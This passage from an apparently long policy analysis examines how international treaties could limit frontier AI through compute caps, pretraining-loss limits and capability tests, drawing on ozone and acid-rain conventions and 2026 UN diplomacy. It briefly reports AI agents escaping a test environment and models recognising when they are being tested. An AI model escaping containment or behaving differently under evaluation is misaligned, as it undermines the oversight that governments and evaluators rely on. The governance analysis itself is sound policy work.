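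The proposal defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but does not specify an acceptable level. For comparison, it cites the typical requirement that nuclear plants keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If governments adopted the same ceiling for the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and experts' estimates for one system ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 a year, the lowest estimate would be a hundredth of the ceiling and the highest would be ten times the ceiling.

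Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, so regulators would not allow the system in this example. That would give its developer a reason to pay for better tests. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that tests for dangerous capabilities are still at an early stage, and suggest that compute or model size could help indicate risk. Methods for detecting how companies around the world use compute also need more research.

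A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first. If AI advanced quickly and nobody had found a reliable way to control it, the group would need to stop outsiders from getting the computing power to build dangerous models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not claim to know how to persuade states to accept such limits.

A government could join the convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe and never ratify the safety protocol, much as Turkey has stayed in the air pollution convention without accepting any limit. Joining the hybrid treaty, however, would mean accepting the strict rules too, so the same government might refuse to join.

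### The declarations of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI had become one of the main subjects at the United Nations. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier.

Finland and Norway led a declaration that week on frontier models, which 22 countries and the European Commission signed. It calls for binding international oversight by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. The declaration creates no legal duties, and about 170 UN members did not sign it.

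Singapore, one of the signatories, went a little further. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) quotes the speech in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The headline makes the proposal sound firmer than it was, since Balakrishnan offered no draft text. He thought it was too late to halt AI development but wanted thorough testing before release and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He also suggested that the world might need a new body to set technical standards. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

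The signatories' leaders met online on 28 October to discuss cooperation on managing risks, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Wong presented the incident-reporting pilot at the meeting and suggested that small groups of interested countries each develop practical tools in one area, building on existing work.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not say it should be a treaty. The deadline would fall after his term ended, under a successor governments had not yet chosen.

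Many participants in Barbados had priorities besides safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's final statement asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in developing countries' ability to build and use AI. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing power that these countries could share. A convention that dealt only with safety would offer developing countries little of this.

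### The American and Chinese positions

The United States objects in principle to international control of AI. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

American domestic policy is similar. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing. In September President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. His administration seeks agreements with other countries mainly on supply chains and economic growth. By the end of June, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, its non-binding initiative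 to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

China took the opposite position at the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. It has supported a UN-led process to create an international institution for AI, and has also started its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Supporting such bodies does not commit China to limiting its own companies' models.

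Zeng, a Chinese researcher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is based in Britain, led a report for the World Internet Conference that also argues for a system centred on the United Nations. The report criticises countries that use export controls to gain an advantage in AI, though it is not an official Chinese statement. Critics of those controls would probably object to a treaty that withheld computing power from outsiders, as the safety protocol might.

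The two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement without them would leave out most of the places where companies can train frontier models. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the two countries have reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents.

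## Whether shared measurement of AI could lead to binding limits

The framework conventions proposed for AI depend on governments accepting general duties now and stricter ones later. For a treaty that begins with measurement, the argument has three premises:

1. States will agree to measure a problem before they agree to limit it.
2. Sharing the data brings them closer to agreement on the risk.
3. A standing body makes it cheaper to add limits later.

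The argument also depends on AI having a measurable quantity that a treaty could limit, like tonnes of sulphur or CFCs. No candidate so far works as well as those did.

### Measuring before limiting

Governments accept measurement more readily than limits. Britain took part in EMEP while refusing the sulphur limit, and the United States reported its greenhouse gas emissions for more than twenty years after it rejected Kyoto. But reporting never led to binding limits in nuclear safety or biodiversity, so a government's willingness to report does not reliably predict whether it will accept a limit. Limits can also come first, since most reporting on CFC production began after governments had agreed on the cuts.

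Even reporting requirements for AI have been fragile. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes President Biden's 2023 order that companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses this as an example of how a change of government can undo cooperation on safety. A treaty obligation to report would be harder to drop because a government would have to withdraw formally, but the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice.

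Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that the United States and China could start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. They could object to this for the same reason that the Soviet Union refused to share the map of sulphur emissions, especially if some of the data centres are on military sites.

### Shared data and agreement on risk

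Shared data helped most with ozone, where governments disagreed partly about the facts and scientists could use models to resolve some of those disagreements. AI forecasters have had nothing as reliable. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that, by June 2022, the best AI model would solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model actually solved 50.3 per cent.

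Experts disagree even more about harm. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years at 14.4 per cent on average. Prominent people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from less than 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Better measurements of today's models might not narrow this range much, because part of the disagreement is about whether people could control systems that nobody has built yet.

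A recent exchange between two companies is more encouraging. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer published the equivalent figures for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures for slowing development.

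Two rivals had released data that companies normally keep secret, and were discussing a common limit. But the data may not have created the agreement, because those who shared their figures may have been willing to act anyway, as with the air pollution protocols. Pachocki had already written in September that no company could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

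### What a standing body could save

A standing body spares governments the need to call a new conference each time. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, point to another advantage. Because states in such a body cannot choose new negotiating partners for every issue, each member knows it will have a say in later rules. Yet the climate conference has met almost every year since 1995, and its members have moved away from treaty limits.

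A standing body would be more useful for AI than it was for sulphur, because any threshold it set would soon be out of date. Scholefield and colleagues report that one proposed treaty would have its parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and that two other researchers suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without full approval by the Parliament. Even a strict treaty could leave many details for later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft, notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

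The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the closest treaty equivalent to the Commission's power, but governments gave up their veto over CFC limits when they could see that CFC use was ending. An AI limit based on computing power would have to become tighter just to keep the same abilities out of reach, and each change would stop developers from doing something that had recently become cheap. Governments would therefore have much more to lose by giving up their veto.

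### Candidates for a measured quantity

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international control of attempts to cool the planet with airborne particles, argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because it limited quantities that parties could measure directly. A limit on ozone loss would have left governments arguing about who was responsible for the loss.

The table compares four measures for AI. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

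| Measure | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it track harm? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, through chips, buildings and electricity use | Loosely | No, because training becomes more efficient |
| Capability tests | Only with access to the model | More closely, for the dangers they cover | Not for long, because models and tests both change |
| Incident counts | Only incidents that become public | Directly, but after the event | No, because use and reporting change |
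| Pretraining loss | Only with the company's help | Loosely | Better than compute, but it omits later training |

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to observe. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and that many chips are hard to hide. But an outsider who can see the data centre cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The methods for checking this are not yet robust enough for a treaty between rivals.

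The link between compute and harm is weaker. Models generally become more capable with more training compute, but this is only an observed pattern. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. These thresholds are not based on a measured level at which danger begins, though the same was true of the first limits on sulphur, CFCs and greenhouse gases.

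Developers can also make a model more dangerous without another large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. A model can also perform better if it uses more compute while answering a question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute rule imposes a duty on this later use.

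Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can alter the results, and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think tests can certify a model as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model gives non-experts the ability to make a weapon.

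Tests also become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Incident counts depend heavily on what people decide to count. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The OECD, working from news stories, counted more than 7,900 in 2024. Most of this twentyfold difference must come from the definitions and sources, not from a change in AI safety over one year. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep a limit in place could cause incidents on purpose, and that a lack of incidents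 with today's models would be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe.

Compute is therefore the most practical way to decide which models to examine, while tests are better for deciding what to do about them.

### How a fixed compute cap weakens

Suppose an ability first takes C₀ operations to train, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

C₀ ÷ gᵗ.

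If g is 3 and the ability first took 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations, then three years later it takes

2.7 × 10²⁷ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁶.

A treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ would at first put this ability well out of reach. Three years later, the same treaty would permit it, although nobody had broken or changed the rule. To keep out everything the cap originally excluded, the parties would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

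A threefold fall is a reasonable assumption but may be too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a similar figure from the falling cost of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a fall of tenfold or more possible, but notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The highest estimate, about 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how cheaply later models match a level that others have already reached.

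| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a cap of 10²⁶ permits after three years, by the compute it first took |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times (*The Price of Progress*) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 times (high end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's higher possibility) | 10²⁹ |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.2 × 10³¹ |

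A cap would still slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect is like multiplying compute by 15 each year, or by 3,375 over three years. If compute stayed at the cap, the efficiency gains alone would be like multiplying it by 27 over the same period.

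The cap might also slow efficiency gains, because researchers need compute to run experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations whose benefits depend on scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If a cap cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, then after three years developers under the cap could achieve only what took 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

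Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors could enforce this by interviewing researchers about their work, since few people can currently advance the field much. But the restriction would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

A cap of 10²⁶ may already be too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many far less. These include models that advanced the state of the art, and a cap at that level at the start of the year would not have stopped Anthropic from training them.

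### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposed measure avoids this problem, because two models with the same loss predict text equally well even if one took much less compute to train. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the measure much better than compute alone for this reason.

But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. A treaty that limited only loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into this stage.

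Companies could also manipulate the loss figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, and its high loss would make it look less capable than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a limit on loss as one part of a wider set of rules. For now, outsiders cannot check the figures, since OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code.

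### The resemblance to ozone

A few companies build frontier models, just as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs in 1987. The supply chain for frontier models is even narrower. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. Most of the chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Countries that controlled the supply could refuse to sell chips to countries outside a treaty, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with non-parties.

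This threat would mean little to the United States, which already has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The comparison with CFCs also fails once a company has trained a model, because a CFC factory has to keep producing but anyone can copy a model. Barnett estimates that a few chips may be enough to run a model that took 100,000 chips to train. The best response is to control training while it still needs large data centres.

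Outside evaluators would give negotiators of an AI treaty an advantage that the ozone negotiators lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some evaluators work inside the company, although both can remove certain information from what the evaluators publish. This access is closer to verification than a questionnaire is. But companies can withdraw it, so governments would need to make it compulsory before a treaty could rely on it.

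The incidents of 2026, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July, might have the same effect as the ozone hole. They were unexpected, and they helped to bring AI safety to the Security Council. However, the British scientists had almost thirty years of readings from one station, which showed a clear trend, whereas the AI incidents are separate events with different causes. The ozone hole alone also did not persuade European governments to accept large cuts. West Germany's change of policy on sulphur suggests that visible damage at home would influence the American and Chinese governments more than further incidents in test environments.

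### Rivalry and secrecy

A country that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain a decisive military advantage, whereas Britain gained none over Norway by burning coal. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so if the United States paused alone for a year and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would overtake it.

Arms control provides the best reply. In the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI, but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. But while inspectors can count missiles and watch a government destroy them, nobody yet knows how to prove that a government has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. This is another reason to apply a limit before training.

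Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than it was for acid rain. Norway could measure Britain's sulphur in its own rain, but training a model leaves no such trace in a neighbouring country. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales can show where a data centre is and roughly how large it is, but not what it is computing.

Governments might agree on a figure that reveals only what the treaty requires, as they did with Soviet sulphur pollution. Barnett proposes chips that must confirm their location in order to work. With further research, monitoring devices might also show whether chips were training a model, without revealing the model.

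### Profit, substitutes and time

The economics of AI look more like those of climate change than those of ozone depletion. A company that secretly trained a model above a binding cap could gain far more than a factory that sold illegal CFC-11, so the penalty for cheating would have to be much larger.

Companies might nevertheless support a common limit because it would also bind their competitors. DuPont did so in 1986, though it also expected to sell substitutes for the chemicals it gave up. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer slower development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. OpenAI promises in a policy statement to support international standards on when development should slow or stop. Companies give up little by making such statements while no limit exists.

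AI has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator can run on a different chemical, but the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the same ones customers pay for. Grey and Segerie list identifiable alternatives among the conditions for Montreal's success, along with scientific consensus and financial help for developing countries. A reliable way to make powerful models safe would help as desulphurisation did, by letting governments keep the benefits while removing most of the harm. Until someone finds one, a treaty could let people keep using existing models, as Barnett proposes, so they would give up only future gains.

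Treaties are also slow. The first limits under the atmospheric conventions entered into force about four to thirteen years after each convention was signed or adopted. If the size of the tasks that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of roughly 90 to 2,700 in the shortest of those periods. Governments could respond by starting with a small group, using national laws in the meantime, or putting a limit in the first treaty instead of waiting for a protocol. But Villalobos and Maas warn that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could fix the rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so difficult to amend.

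### Conditional limits and when to relax them

Some recent proposals try to deal with uncertainty by making the limit conditional. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a compute threshold, above which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Because the audits would assess risk, the threshold would not have to separate safe models from dangerous ones by itself, though an outdated threshold would still let some dangerous models escape the audits.

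Pachocki's idea is also conditional. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone.

These proposals reverse the burden of proof in the Vienna Convention, which required governments to act against an activity only if it was found to cause harm or to be likely to cause it. Scientific doubt postpones a limit under that rule, but it would keep a conditional AI limit in place, which would give developers a reason to pay for research to resolve that doubt.

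Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, and studies when governments should relax the cap. None of the treaties he surveyed, including START, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, contains a condition for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for countries that want to withdraw.

According to Finke, a good condition should reflect the real risk, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and preferably have worked before. These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that a fixed date has passed, but the date is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the wait preparing for a rush. An expert panel could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its conclusions.

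As a compromise, a treaty could relax its limit when an AI system passes a safety test, but that could be too soon. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree on them. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

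Finke presents this as a variation on the Vienna Convention, but he would impose the limit immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be settled later, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. This addresses the problem of delay, but governments would have to start with a limit, which the parties to all five earlier conventions avoided doing.

The cap would also become less restrictive while the organisation worked. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after five years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow abilities that had originally required 2.4 × 10²⁸. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap, but the parties would probably have to lower it several times before deciding when to raise it.

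The agreement ends after five years unless the parties renew it, so a government that wanted to remove the cap could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. By contrast, the last CFC cut in the original Montreal Protocol would take effect unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it. A similar rule for AI would keep the cap in place until most governments accepted the evidence for raising it, but fewer governments might sign.
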